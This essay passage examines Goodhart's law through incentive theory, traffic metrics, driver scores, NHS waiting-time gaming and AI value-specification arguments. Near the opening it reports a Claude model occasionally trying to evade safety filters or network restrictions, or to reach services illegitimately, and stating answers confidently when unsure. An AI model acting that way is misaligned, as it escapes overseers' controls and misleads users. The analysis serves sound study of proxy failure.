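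Models can break rules far less often in actual use than in tests that invite cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in internal use, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. It did so while trying to finish the user's task. Most everyday requests give a model no reason to break a rule, so the rate on impossible problems could still be much higher.

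The same system card reports that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims and, in a surprising number of cases, stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. Counting loopholes would not reveal these problems. A reward that credits correct answers but does not penalise confident mistakes could produce them alongside higher accuracy, though so could other features of training.

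## People and institutions held to one measure

Employers who pay by results have the same problem as designers of reward functions, because they can usually measure only part of the work they want done. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave economists their standard model of this problem. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

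### Paying for one task out of two

In the model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks. A teacher, for example, might divide hers between basic skills and teaching pupils to think. Test scores measure her effort on basic skills, with some random error, but nothing measures her effort on the other task. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results, paid at a rate α. The school sets the rate, and she then decides how to divide her effort. Because the school can predict her decision, it picks the rate that does the most good after subtracting the burden that the extra effort and uncertain income place on her.

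Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends 20 hours a week teaching tested skills and 20 teaching untested ones. Adding *d*₁ hours to the first and *d*₂ to the second costs her *d*₁²/2 + *d*₂²/2 + *d*₁*d*₂/2 dollars in effort. The last term means that more time on one task makes time on the other more tiring, so the tasks compete.

1. The school offers α dollars for each extra hour's worth of tested results. She adds hours until the next one would cost her more than α, which gives *d*₁ + *d*₂/2 = α.
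2. Untested teaching earns no bonus, so she cuts it until another hour of it would cost her nothing. That gives *d*₂ + *d*₁/2 = 0.
3. Together these mean that for every two hours she adds to tested skills, she takes one from untested skills. With a bonus of $3, she adds four hours and drops two.

Whether the bonus is a good idea depends on what the lost hours were worth. The table assumes that an hour of tested teaching is worth $6 to the school and ignores error in the scores.

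| Value of an untested hour | Change in the value of teaching with a $3 bonus | After subtracting her $6 of effort | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | +$12 | +$6 | $3 |
| $12 | $0 | −$6 | None |
| $18 | −$12 | −$18 | −$3 |

In the last row, the school would do best by penalising good test results. Because it cannot pay for untested teaching directly, it can encourage that teaching only by making tested teaching less rewarding.

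The general formula for the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more costly to her as she does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much one task raises the cost of the other. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½. If *r*σ² is 4, the best bonus in the first row falls from $3 to 75 cents. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

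If the worker cares only about her total hours, any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes an hour on it pay better than an hour on the other task, so she abandons the other completely. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage she has no reason to favour either task and will divide her time as the employer asks.

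Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality. The model also fits how fast-food restaurants pay the people who run them. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. But the model was designed to explain why incentive pay is rare, so these patterns support it less than a successful new prediction would.

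The worker's attention corresponds to the limited budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and the unmeasured task corresponds to the omitted attribute. In the theorem, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum, but the teacher with the $3 bonus still spends 18 hours a week on untested skills because she has motives besides the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay.

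A city can pay its traffic engineer a fixed salary and rely on her wish to do the job well. The designer of a machine optimiser lacks this option. If the city gave an automated traffic system the same reward whatever happened, the system would learn nothing, because no behaviour would score better than any other.

### Traffic delay in California's environmental reviews

A measure can distort decisions even when no one's bonus depends on it. The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies to review the environmental effects of new developments. Agencies long relied on *level of service*, a measure of how much cars are delayed, to assess traffic. According to the City of Los Altos, the theory was that sitting in traffic is itself an effect on the human environment.

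Delay depends mostly on how busy the nearby roads already are. Suppose a developer could build 100 homes either downtown, where residents would drive a total of 1,500 miles a day, or at the edge of the city, where they would drive 4,500. The new cars would add eight seconds to the average wait at the downtown junctions, which are nearly full, but only one second at the edge, where the junctions are almost empty. The edge is the better site if judged by delay, even though its residents would drive three times as far. These numbers are invented, but *Assessing Transportation Impacts Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Rather Than Level of Service* describes the same incentive in the old measure, which encouraged sprawl and penalised denser projects where people could walk, cycle or take a bus.

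The usual remedies made this worse. According to San Diego County's *What is Senate Bill 743?*, a project that caused too much delay could make up for it with new or wider roads, traffic signals or turn lanes. Caltrans, the state's transport department, links this focus on delay to greater road capacity and more driving. Reviews meant to protect the environment therefore pushed cities to build for cars.

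Caltrans' *SB 743 at 10* recounts that Senate Bill 743, passed in 2013, ordered a change to methods that would better promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, cleaner air, a transport network that serves more than cars, and efficient access to destinations. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research (2018) proposed *vehicle miles travelled*, the amount of driving a project would add. Agencies have had to use this measure in environmental reviews since 1 July 2020, and traffic delay generally no longer counts as a significant environmental effect.

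The new measure is closer to the bill's goals, but it is still a proxy. It counts a mile driven past a school the same as a mile on an empty highway. Cities may also still use delay outside environmental review, according to a guide to the law from ITE (2021), the transport engineers' professional body. They need it to time signals, and sometimes to assess noise or safety. A city could therefore still demand a wider junction from a project that has passed its environmental review.

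So far, research on the change has concentrated on how local governments carried it out. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Instead of Level of Service as a Metric* lists the difficulties people expected, including small budgets, an entrenched habit of measuring delay, and little established practice in estimating miles driven. A companion study, the National Center's *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, also looked at whether governments check how much driving finished projects produce. The figure in a review is a forecast, so a city can't tell whether its forecasts are accurate unless it measures driving after projects are built.

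It would be hard to isolate the rule's effect on driving itself, because the rule became compulsory during a pandemic that had already changed how people travelled, and because a development can take years to go from approval to occupation. There is therefore much better evidence about what the delay measure encouraged than about what its replacement has achieved.

### Driver safety scores

Car makers and insurers now score individual drivers. In 2021 Tesla introduced a Safety Score, whose first version combined collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and the car switching off its driver-assistance system because the driver had ignored its warnings. Tesla used the score to decide which owners could try its unfinished self-driving software, and in some American states it used a score of this type to set insurance premiums. General Motors' Smart Driver programme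 counted hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeds above 80 miles an hour and driving late at night.

Crashes are too rare to judge one driver by within a few months. Hard braking can serve as a proxy because it is much more common and tends to accompany dangerous driving.

There is good evidence that monitoring can make people safer. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount for agreeing to be tracked for a time. Careful drivers were more likely to agree, which would make the programme look effective even if it changed nothing. But the drivers who joined became about 30 per cent safer while they were monitored, judged by their insurance claims. Miremad Soleymanian, Charles Weinberg and Ting Zhu found that drivers in a similar programme cut their daily hard braking by about 21 per cent over six months, without driving less.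 Jin and Vasserman's result is stronger evidence of safety because claims are an outcome that isn't part of the score. Drivers could have reduced hard braking by leaving more room, or only by avoiding the brake.

Soon after Tesla's safety score appeared, some owners wrote on social media that they had driven through yellow lights to avoid losing points. The score counted braking as hard above about 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour needs about 54 metres to stop at that rate. If the light changes when the driver is 40 metres away, she can stop safely on a dry road, but only by braking hard enough to lower her score. Driving through instead resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because she avoids hard braking, which is a sign of danger, without removing the danger.

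Those posts are anecdotes, so they can't show how many drivers behaved this way. The 30 per cent figure is an average that includes any bad adaptation by the insurer's customers, so the benefits outweighed it in that programme. Tesla used a different formula and offered a different prize, so the benefits may not have outweighed the bad adaptation there.

### Gaming in English hospitals

English hospitals provide a larger test. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each National Health Service (NHS) organisation, and managers could lose their jobs over a poor one. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, though a few key targets, including waiting times, mattered most. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

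The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost none of the patients waiting for non-emergency admission in England had waited over a year, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

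Bevan and Hood doubted how much of this was real, since much of the data came from the organisations being assessed and nobody audited it systematically. Official figures for 2004–05 put 96 per cent of A&E patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. Patients may have misremembered their waits, but the gap is large. The ambulance evidence is harder to explain innocently. The target was to reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance organisations had "corrected" slower times. These organisations' records had a spike of responses just under eight minutes and suspiciously few just over.

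Other hospitals changed how they handled patients. Some kept people waiting in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In surveys, doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance.

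In the worst case, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. This harm could have happened even if the hospital had reported every waiting time honestly. The hospital moved appointments from an unmeasured task to a measured one, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

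Bevan and Hood reviewed studies in which 7 to 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target. They concluded that nobody knew how far gaming had offset the reported gains.

### Whether patients really waited less

To find out, economists needed a comparison that didn't rely on hospitals' reports of their own success. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, after which only England adopted the tough targets. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) therefore subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, using records of non-emergency patients from 1997 to 2004.

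They found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than they otherwise would have, without sending them home sooner or treating fewer emergencies.

A hospital could make its official list look shorter by suspending patients, supposedly because they weren't ready for treatment, or by removing them. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals did more of both when they were close to missing a target. Each extra percentage point of the list in danger of breaching the limit was associated with about 2 per cent more suspensions and 2.5 per cent more removals, but also with nearly 1 per cent more admissions. Suspensions can't explain the 13 days, because the researchers counted from the decision to admit a patient to the day of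 admission, including any time suspended. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the share of people facing long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 15.8 per cent. However, within England, hospitals under more pressure from the targets had no more or fewer deaths than others, so it's hard to attribute the fall to the targets. Death rates are also a crude measure of care, since they wouldn't reflect the 25 patients who lost their sight, or anyone who came off a waiting list and never got treatment.

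OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes a later study of 161 English hospital organisations. Those with shorter waits readmitted more patients within 28 days, but their patients also reported larger improvements in health. One explanation is that some hospitals shortened waits by becoming more efficient and others by discharging people too early. These are correlations, so other differences between the hospitals might also explain them.

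In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied the four-hour limit in A&E, starting from the large spike of patients whose recorded stay ended right at four hours. They estimated how long patients would have waited without the target by drawing a smooth curve through the times unaffected by the spike. They then compared patients' treatment and survival with what that curve implied.

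The four-hour target cut waits by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, for the patients it affected. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, apparently often just to meet the target, since the extra patients received little treatment there. These admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, and deaths within a year fell by about 3 per cent. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the one-year death rate fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, which meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

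Gruber and colleagues also tested whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions saved these lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, and the benefit varied between those groups. It also increased admissions by different amounts depending on how crowded the wards were, but the benefit hardly varied with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits saved the lives. The estimate assumes that staff didn't choose which patients to hurry according to their chances of survival. The patients they hurried had similar recorded characteristics to the others, though staff may have noticed things that weren't recorded.

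The spike at four hours is therefore evidence of both distortion and benefit. Bevan and Hood list a similar spike among the signs of gaming, and gaming may explain part of it, particularly in the early years they studied. But falsifying waiting times doesn't save lives. If Gruber and colleagues are right, the target worked because long waits in A&E are dangerous in themselves, so improving the proxy also advanced the goal. At the eye hospital, by contrast, seeing new patients sooner did nothing for people whose follow-up appointments the hospital had cancelled.

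### When people adopt the measure as their goal

A manager who games a target still knows that the target and patients' health are different things. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what happens when people stop making that distinction. They start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and let the simplified version take over their thinking. For example, someone buys a step counter to improve her health, and a year later she is walking on a sore ankle to reach 10,000 steps. Nguyen's other examples include researchers who come to care about citation counts, and applicants who choose the highest-ranked law school without first asking what they want from a legal education.

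Nguyen argues that a person who adopts a step count as her own value has handed over a job she should do herself, which is working out what her values mean in her own life and adjusting them as she learns. His objection applies even if she is perfectly happy with her steps. An institution designed the number to be easy to collect and to mean the same thing everywhere, so it had to ignore the details of any particular life. When she adopts the number as her own value, she loses those details too.

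The multitask model can't represent this change, because in the model the teacher's preferences stay the same whatever the school pays her. Value capture would gradually reduce the 18 hours she still gives to untested skills. If the school later scrapped the bonus, she might not go back to 20 hours.

Accounting researchers have run experiments on a similar effect they call *surrogation*, in which managers come to treat a measure of a strategy as though it were the strategy. For example, managers at a company that wants satisfied customers might start to think that the goal is a high score on its satisfaction survey. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had participants play managers, and found that those paid on a single measure were more prone to surrogation than those paid on several measures of the same strategy. In a further experiment, participants who had helped choose the strategy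 were less prone to it, presumably because they had thought about what the measures were for.

Surrogation is hard to separate from self-interest. A manager who earns a bonus for survey scores has reason to raise them even if she knows that a score isn't satisfaction. Wells Fargo, a common example of surrogation, has this problem. The American bank tracked how many products each customer held, as a sign of lasting relationships, and its staff opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. Michael Harris and Tayler blame surrogation, but the staff also had demanding sales quotas and feared for their jobs, which could explain the accounts even if they understood the bank's strategy. The experiments are better evidence that surrogation exists, though a short laboratory task can't show how a measure changes someone over a career.

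Adopting a measure as a goal isn't always bad. Propper and colleagues suggest that the waiting-time targets may have acted as a "mission" for NHS staff, because most of society saw long waiting lists as a problem. If so, the targets led staff to work harder without extra pay. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, and they also offer two others, that hospitals had years of warning in which to reorganise and that the government was giving them more money.

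### In defence of simple measures

Some people who have worked under a single target want to keep it. Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, consultants in emergency medicine, defended the four-hour limit in an article reported by Medical Xpress (2017). They saw no realistic alternative, and valued the target as a simple measure that everyone understood and that kept patients moving through the whole hospital. They also recalled that before the target, A&E departments were full, waits were long and care was poor.

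A clear target can also be fairer to managers. Bevan and Hood describe the older way of running public services as a "double bind", in which officials had to pursue conflicting aims, some of them unstated, and so failed whatever they did. With one published target, a manager at least knows in advance what counts as success, and the public can see whether she achieved it. Scotland announced in 2000 that it expected waits of no more than nine months by the end of 2003, but it didn't publish each hospital's figures or monitor them strictly, and long waits became more common. Bevan and Hood criticise targets but don't recommend abolishing them, because the alternatives have well-known problems too.

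Simple measures also make comparison possible. Propper and colleagues could compare waits in England and Scotland because both countries recorded the same two dates for every patient. They couldn't compare suspensions and removals, which the two countries recorded differently, so the extent of that manipulation is less certain. A richer description of each patient's experience might have been more accurate, but far harder to combine across hundreds of hospitals or to use to challenge a government's claim of success.

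This defence doesn't justify every feature of a target. When NHS England planned to drop the four-hour limit, Black (2022) argued in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* for keeping it, because waits much longer than four hours noticeably increase deaths among patients who need a bed. That is a strong reason to measure long waits, but a weaker reason to use a single cut-off. Once a patient has been in A&E for more than four hours, the hospital has missed the target for her and gets no more credit for finding her a bed after five hours than after twelve.

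## What the models assume about human values

Waiting-time targets in English hospitals seem to have done good where short waits mattered in themselves, and harm where meeting the targets displaced more important care. The prediction that optimising a proxy will usually do harm therefore depends on what people value, and the models behind it rest on assumptions that may be false.

### Which way the errors run

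One assumption is that optimising hard for a proxy gives people less of what they value than the proxy indicates. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. The paper introduced a mirror-image goal, V′ = 2U − V, where U is the proxy and V is the goal it stands in for. Whenever U does worse than expected for V, it does better than expected for V′.

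In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong gives the example of a factory that wants nails but has a powerful machine maximise the number of straight pieces of metal. To add some numbers, suppose the factory starts with 1,000 pieces, 950 of them nails. The machine then takes over more and more of the world's metal until it makes a million pieces, none of them nails. The proxy U, the number of pieces, rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while V, the number of nails, falls from 950 to zero. But V′, which is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, rises from 1,050 to 2,000,000.

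Nobody wants V′, but Armstrong's point is that people can dismiss it only because they already know what factories are for.

He makes this more exact with a designer who knows the proxy but not its error, E = V − U. If the designer thinks each possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average, and the expected value of any plan is simply its proxy score. The designer should then maximise the proxy as hard as possible. To expect harm, the designer has to believe that the error falls by more than the proxy rises:

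E(start) − E(end) > U(end) − U(start).

In the nail factory, the error falls by 999,950 (from −50 to −1,000,000) while the proxy rises by 999,000. The difference, 950, is the number of nails lost.

Readers who commented on *The reverse Goodhart problem* offered a general reason to expect such a fall. One argued that two quantities should be presumed unrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be correlated. Strong optimisation takes the world far outside the conditions in which anyone saw the proxy and the goal rise together, so their past correlation isn't a good enough reason to expect it to continue. This applies to national income and human flourishing, for example. By contrast, national income will stay correlated with "twice national income minus flourishing", but only because it is part of that quantity. Laws of physics can also maintain a correlation. An object's mass tracks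 its number of protons and neutrons over an enormous range, though an optimiser powerful enough to make a black hole would break even that correlation.

Armstrong replied that V and V′ are almost equally hard to define, so the complexity of human values can't explain why people expect trouble with one and not the other. Another commenter compared V′ to a bull's-eye drawn after the shot, because a designer picks U while aiming for V, whereas V′ is defined to suit U. The comparison seems right, and it is a good reason to think reverse cases are rarer than ordinary ones.

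However, a broken correlation doesn't by itself make things worse than they are today. We should expect the goal to drift back to its average over the states the optimiser might reach, as happened with heavy-tailed errors. That is a loss only if the present is better than the average. One commenter on the nail-factory post concluded that the harm comes from optimising when things are already unusually good. It is safe to assume that the present is better than average for a working city, which is far better than a random arrangement of roads, signals and buildings, but less safe for an institution that is already failing.

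The harm also depends on how much the person cares about the omitted value. The same commenter imagined someone who values *x* + 2*y* but maximises only *x*, with *x* + *y* limited to 20. If *x* starts at 2 and *y* at 10, true utility rises from 22 to 30 as *x* grows to 10 and the limit is reached. After that, *x* can grow only if *y* shrinks, and true utility falls to 20 when *y* reaches zero. If the person valued 2*x* + *y* instead, true utility would rise throughout, from 14 to 40.

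In Armstrong's most natural example of a reverse case, someone wants the highest average welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst-off. An average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, so if the worst-off district in a city reaches 8 out of 10, the average is at least 8. But the average can still fall along the way. If three districts score 3, 9 and 9, moving them all to 4 raises the proxy from 3 to 4 and lowers the average from 7 to 4.

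### Whether returns diminish

Sacrificing everything else to one good does the most damage when each further unit of it benefits people less than the last. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong illustrates the case where each unit is worth the same, using a robot that can move one square left or right each turn or stay where it is. One possible reward is the number of turns the robot spends on the left square, and the other is the number it spends on the right square. The centre square earns nothing under either. The robot can't find out which reward is correct.

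Suppose the left-hand reward is 60 per cent likely and the robot has 100 turns. If we ignore the first move, staying on the left earns 60 on average and staying on the right earns 40. Shuttling between them earns 25, because the robot spends half its time in the centre. The robot should therefore stay on the left, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that it will earn nothing there.

Armstrong argues that this is less unfair than it looks. Suppose someone cares only about the right-hand square and doesn't yet know which reward the robot will rate as more likely. If the two rewards are equally likely to be favoured, the rule "pursue the more likely reward" gives her 50 turns on average, compared with 25 if the robot moves back and forth. Splitting the time with a single move across would give her slightly under 50. She has reason to object only once she learns that her reward is the less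 likely one.

Diminishing returns change the robot's best plan. If *n* turns on the correct square are worth √*n* instead of *n*, the robot should spend about 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right. In Armstrong's version, which has no fixed end, even very slightly diminishing returns make the robot keep coming back to both squares for ever. But how evenly it divides its time depends on how fast the returns diminish. If *n* turns are worth *n*^0.9, the robot should spend only about 2 turns in 100 on the right.

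Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know that more of one thing they value doesn't fully make up for losing another, even when the models they use are linear. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as a world with both. He adds that a universe without people or anything like them would be a failure, which is worse than a zero on a linear scale.

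This is plausible for friendship and fun, but some values don't have diminishing returns. Preventing the thousandth road death matters as much as preventing the first. Returns can also increase. A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* suggested a true utility of *x*² + *y*, with *x* as the proxy, and compared it to a game with an expert strategy (*x*) and a beginner's strategy (*y*). A player with ten hours gets 10 by spending them all on the beginner's strategy and 100 by spending them all on the expert one. Moving the first half-hour to the expert strategy lowers the total from 10 to 9.75, so a player who stopped at the first drop would never discover the higher total.

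Harm also doesn't require diminishing returns. On the website that ranked posts, each attribute added value at a constant rate, but raising one attribute became harder and harder. Armstrong makes a similar point about the Pareto front. If the front bulges outwards, compromises do well on every goal and a small error in the weights has a small effect, but if it is flat, a small error can move the optimiser to one end.

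### When a machine can average over possible goals

Armstrong uses these results to say when it would be safe for a machine to maximise an average over several candidate goals. He lists four conditions:

- The machine weights every candidate by its probability, instead of maximising only the likeliest.
- The ideal goal is among the candidates, and nothing about the method makes its probability unduly low.
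- The designer has put the candidates on a common scale, so that the machine doesn't favour goals that are easy to score highly on.
- If the ideal goal has diminishing returns, the candidates include them.

Averaging the rewards and picking the likeliest one led the robot to the same square, but they can lead to different ones. Suppose another square is worth 0.9 a turn whichever reward is correct. A robot that averages will go there, because staying on the left is worth only 0.6 a turn on average. A robot that considers only the likelier reward will stay on the left for the extra 0.1 a turn.

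Commenters doubted that anyone could get the diminishing returns right. The exact shape is hard to infer, and a wrong guess could cause a milder version of the original problem. If the designer averages over many possible shapes, those with the most slowly diminishing returns may dominate. For example, when *n* is 100 turns, √*n* is only 10. Armstrong proposes rescaling them, but admits that every standard way of doing so introduces some distortion.

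A more serious objection is that the right goal may be missing from the list. Armstrong accepts this and considers it probably the most important problem in the area. Designers tend to write down simple goals and treat simpler ones as more probable, but the ideal goal is likely to be complicated. Suppose a city lists ten candidate goals that weight speed, safety and clean air differently, and none of them includes quiet. Their average also omits quiet, so it is still a subset proxy and the theorem about omitted attributes applies to it. Weighting the other three values carefully does not help residents who need quiet to sleep.

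### An ideal commute that isn't zero

Many models also assume that more of each attribute is always better. Cross and colleagues rely on this assumption when they study proxies that include every value, because it guarantees that the best state lies on the Pareto front. Without it, optimising a proxy that includes all the right attributes could still increase some of them too far.

Official prices for travel time count every minute saved as a gain, but Redmond and Mokhtarian (2001), in *The positive utility of the commute*, found that most workers don't want a commute of zero. They analysed survey answers from 1,300 people with jobs, using a survey posted in 1998 to households in three neighbourhoods of the San Francisco Bay Area. Respondents gave their ideal length for a one-way trip after reading that some people value the commute as a transition between work and home, while others find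 it stressful or a waste of time.

People's ideal commute averaged 15.8 minutes, and their actual commute averaged 29.6. Only 1.2 per cent gave an ideal of zero, while nearly a third wanted 20 minutes or more. About 52 per cent had a commute more than five minutes longer than their ideal, and 42 per cent were within five minutes of it. The other 7 per cent wanted a longer commute, and half of them were travelling for ten minutes or less.

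Suppose a worker has the average commute and the average ideal commute, and loses one point of utility for each minute between the two. Her ideal is 15.8 minutes, 13.8 minutes shorter than her current commute. Cutting her commute to zero would leave her 15.8 minutes from her ideal, slightly worse off than at the start, even if no other value suffered.

The survey probably overstates people's ideal commute time. Redmond and Mokhtarian suspected that some people had given a realistic figure instead of an ideal one, so they asked two focus groups about this. Some participants said they hadn't thought zero was a possible answer, but few switched to it when given the chance. Some who had answered zero changed their minds after listening to the others. A second question gave a weaker result. When asked whether they would like to commute more or less than they did, under 2 per cent said more. The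 researchers think people may be embarrassed to admit wanting more, and the question also left it unclear whether "more" meant longer trips or more frequent ones.

A defender of the assumption could say that commuters want two things, a fast journey and a quarter of an hour to themselves. A faster journey is then always better as long as they keep the quiet time, and the proxy's fault is that it omits that time. Commuters quoted in newspapers did say they used the trip to plan the day or wind down. If this view is right, the city should help people find that time elsewhere, but if commuters value the journey itself, it should stop cutting journey times at about 16 minutes. The focus groups give slight evidence that the journey itself matters, because one participant who worked at home part of the week and another who used to do so full-time both still preferred to have some commute.

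A city that cuts its average trip from 30 minutes to 25 can safely assume that most people want shorter trips. The assumption becomes dangerous if an optimiser can cut trips much further, or if it shortens trips for people who already think theirs are too short.

### Whether losing one value ruins the rest

In most of the models so far, leaving out a value makes the outcome worse. In *Value is Fragile*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further, arguing that a future not shaped in detail by human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks such a future would be dull. Strangeness alone wouldn't bother him, since he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand.

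Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, people's wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except that one might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the right feelings, but not whether they were true, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most damage.

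*Complexity of value*, a short reference page, compares specifying human values to dialling a telephone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect the caller to someone who is 90 per cent like the friend they wanted.

The comparison assumes a particular way of combining values. Suppose a future scores between 0 and 1 on sympathy, novelty and consciousness. If its worth is the product of the scores, a zero on any of them makes it worthless, but if its worth is their average, a future with no novelty can still be two-thirds as good as the best one. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, because it is hard to see what friendship or discovery would be worth if nobody experienced them. It is less obviously right for novelty, since someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would not object to a mind that repeats its best hour for ever. Someone who cares above all about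 preventing suffering might even accept a universe of paperclips, because it would contain no suffering.

Yudkowsky claims only that more than one of these losses would be fatal, not that all of them would be. Many of the values in a proxy for city traffic are surely not fatal to lose. For example, a noisy city is worse than a quiet one but still has value.

Some critics reply that any capable machine would develop something like boredom on its own, because it would have to try new things to be good at science and engineering. Yudkowsky answers that most such machines would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved. His argument is convincing for a machine with no rivals, but it doesn't settle what would happen if machines had to keep competing, because exploration might then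 always remain useful.

Another objection is that the usual examples involve large errors. A machine that maximises paperclips has no human values at all, rather than slightly mistaken ones. A machine with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty would behave almost like an honest one in everyday situations, and only a very wide search would be likely to find cases where the two differ sharply. A machine whose goal is easy to satisfy, such as making at least one paperclip, would leave nearly everything as it was. So would a machine that gave other people's wishes enough weight to leave them resources. How fragile value is therefore depends on how a machine optimises as well as on what it values.

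### How close a proxy has to be

Fragility also depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Cross's informal account of the work with his colleagues, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, gives the example of an AI agent that controls two railway switches. People and the agent value the four possible settings as follows:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
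| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, so it would pass a test that allows one mistake in four, and would then choose the crash.

Cross and colleagues study a test that samples states of the world and requires an agent's values to be close to people's in all but a small share of them. They prove that if the states form a continuous range, a proxy can pass the test, however strict it is, and still lead a powerful optimiser to the worst possible state. Such a proxy matches people's values almost everywhere but has a very thin spike of high value at the worst state. If the spike is thin enough, the test will almost never sample it, but the optimiser will find it. With a finite number of states, a strict enough test can rule such proxies out.

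A different standard of closeness gives the opposite result. Suppose the proxy is within 0.1 of people's values in every state. The state the agent picks scores at least as high on the proxy as the best state does, so its true value is at most 0.2 below the best. On the railway, the agent would choose a setting worth at least 0.7. Small errors therefore do little harm if they stay small in every state, and Yudkowsky's argument holds only if errors become large in unfamiliar states.

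Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter standard would exclude the worst outcomes, but they doubt anyone could enforce it, because a single spike in the proxy that sampling missed would violate it. A proxy with such a spike is artificial, however. One could estimate how likely training is to produce one by treating simpler proxies as more probable, but according to the same post, the choice of formal language for measuring simplicity can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low. The argument for fragility therefore gives strong reason to think catastrophe is possible but little indication of how likely it is.

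### Whether there is a true utility to miss

All these arguments compare a proxy with a true utility. Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, set out to write about AI designs that would escape Goodhart's law, but came to think this comparison had led him to talk nonsense. In his view, people are physical systems with no fixed set of true values inside them, and anyone who attributes values to them must first choose a method for doing so.

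Steiner argues that no single way of inferring a person's values from her behaviour is privileged, and that different ways can give very different values. For example, a resident might sign a petition for slower traffic and then speed past her neighbours' houses on the way to work. One method treats the petition as her real view and the speeding as a lapse. Another treats the speeding as her real preference and the petition as a gesture that took little effort. A third accepts both wishes as hers and needs a rule for settling the conflict. An observer also has to decide which circumstances to study her in, and how to extend the result to a city unlike any she has seen.

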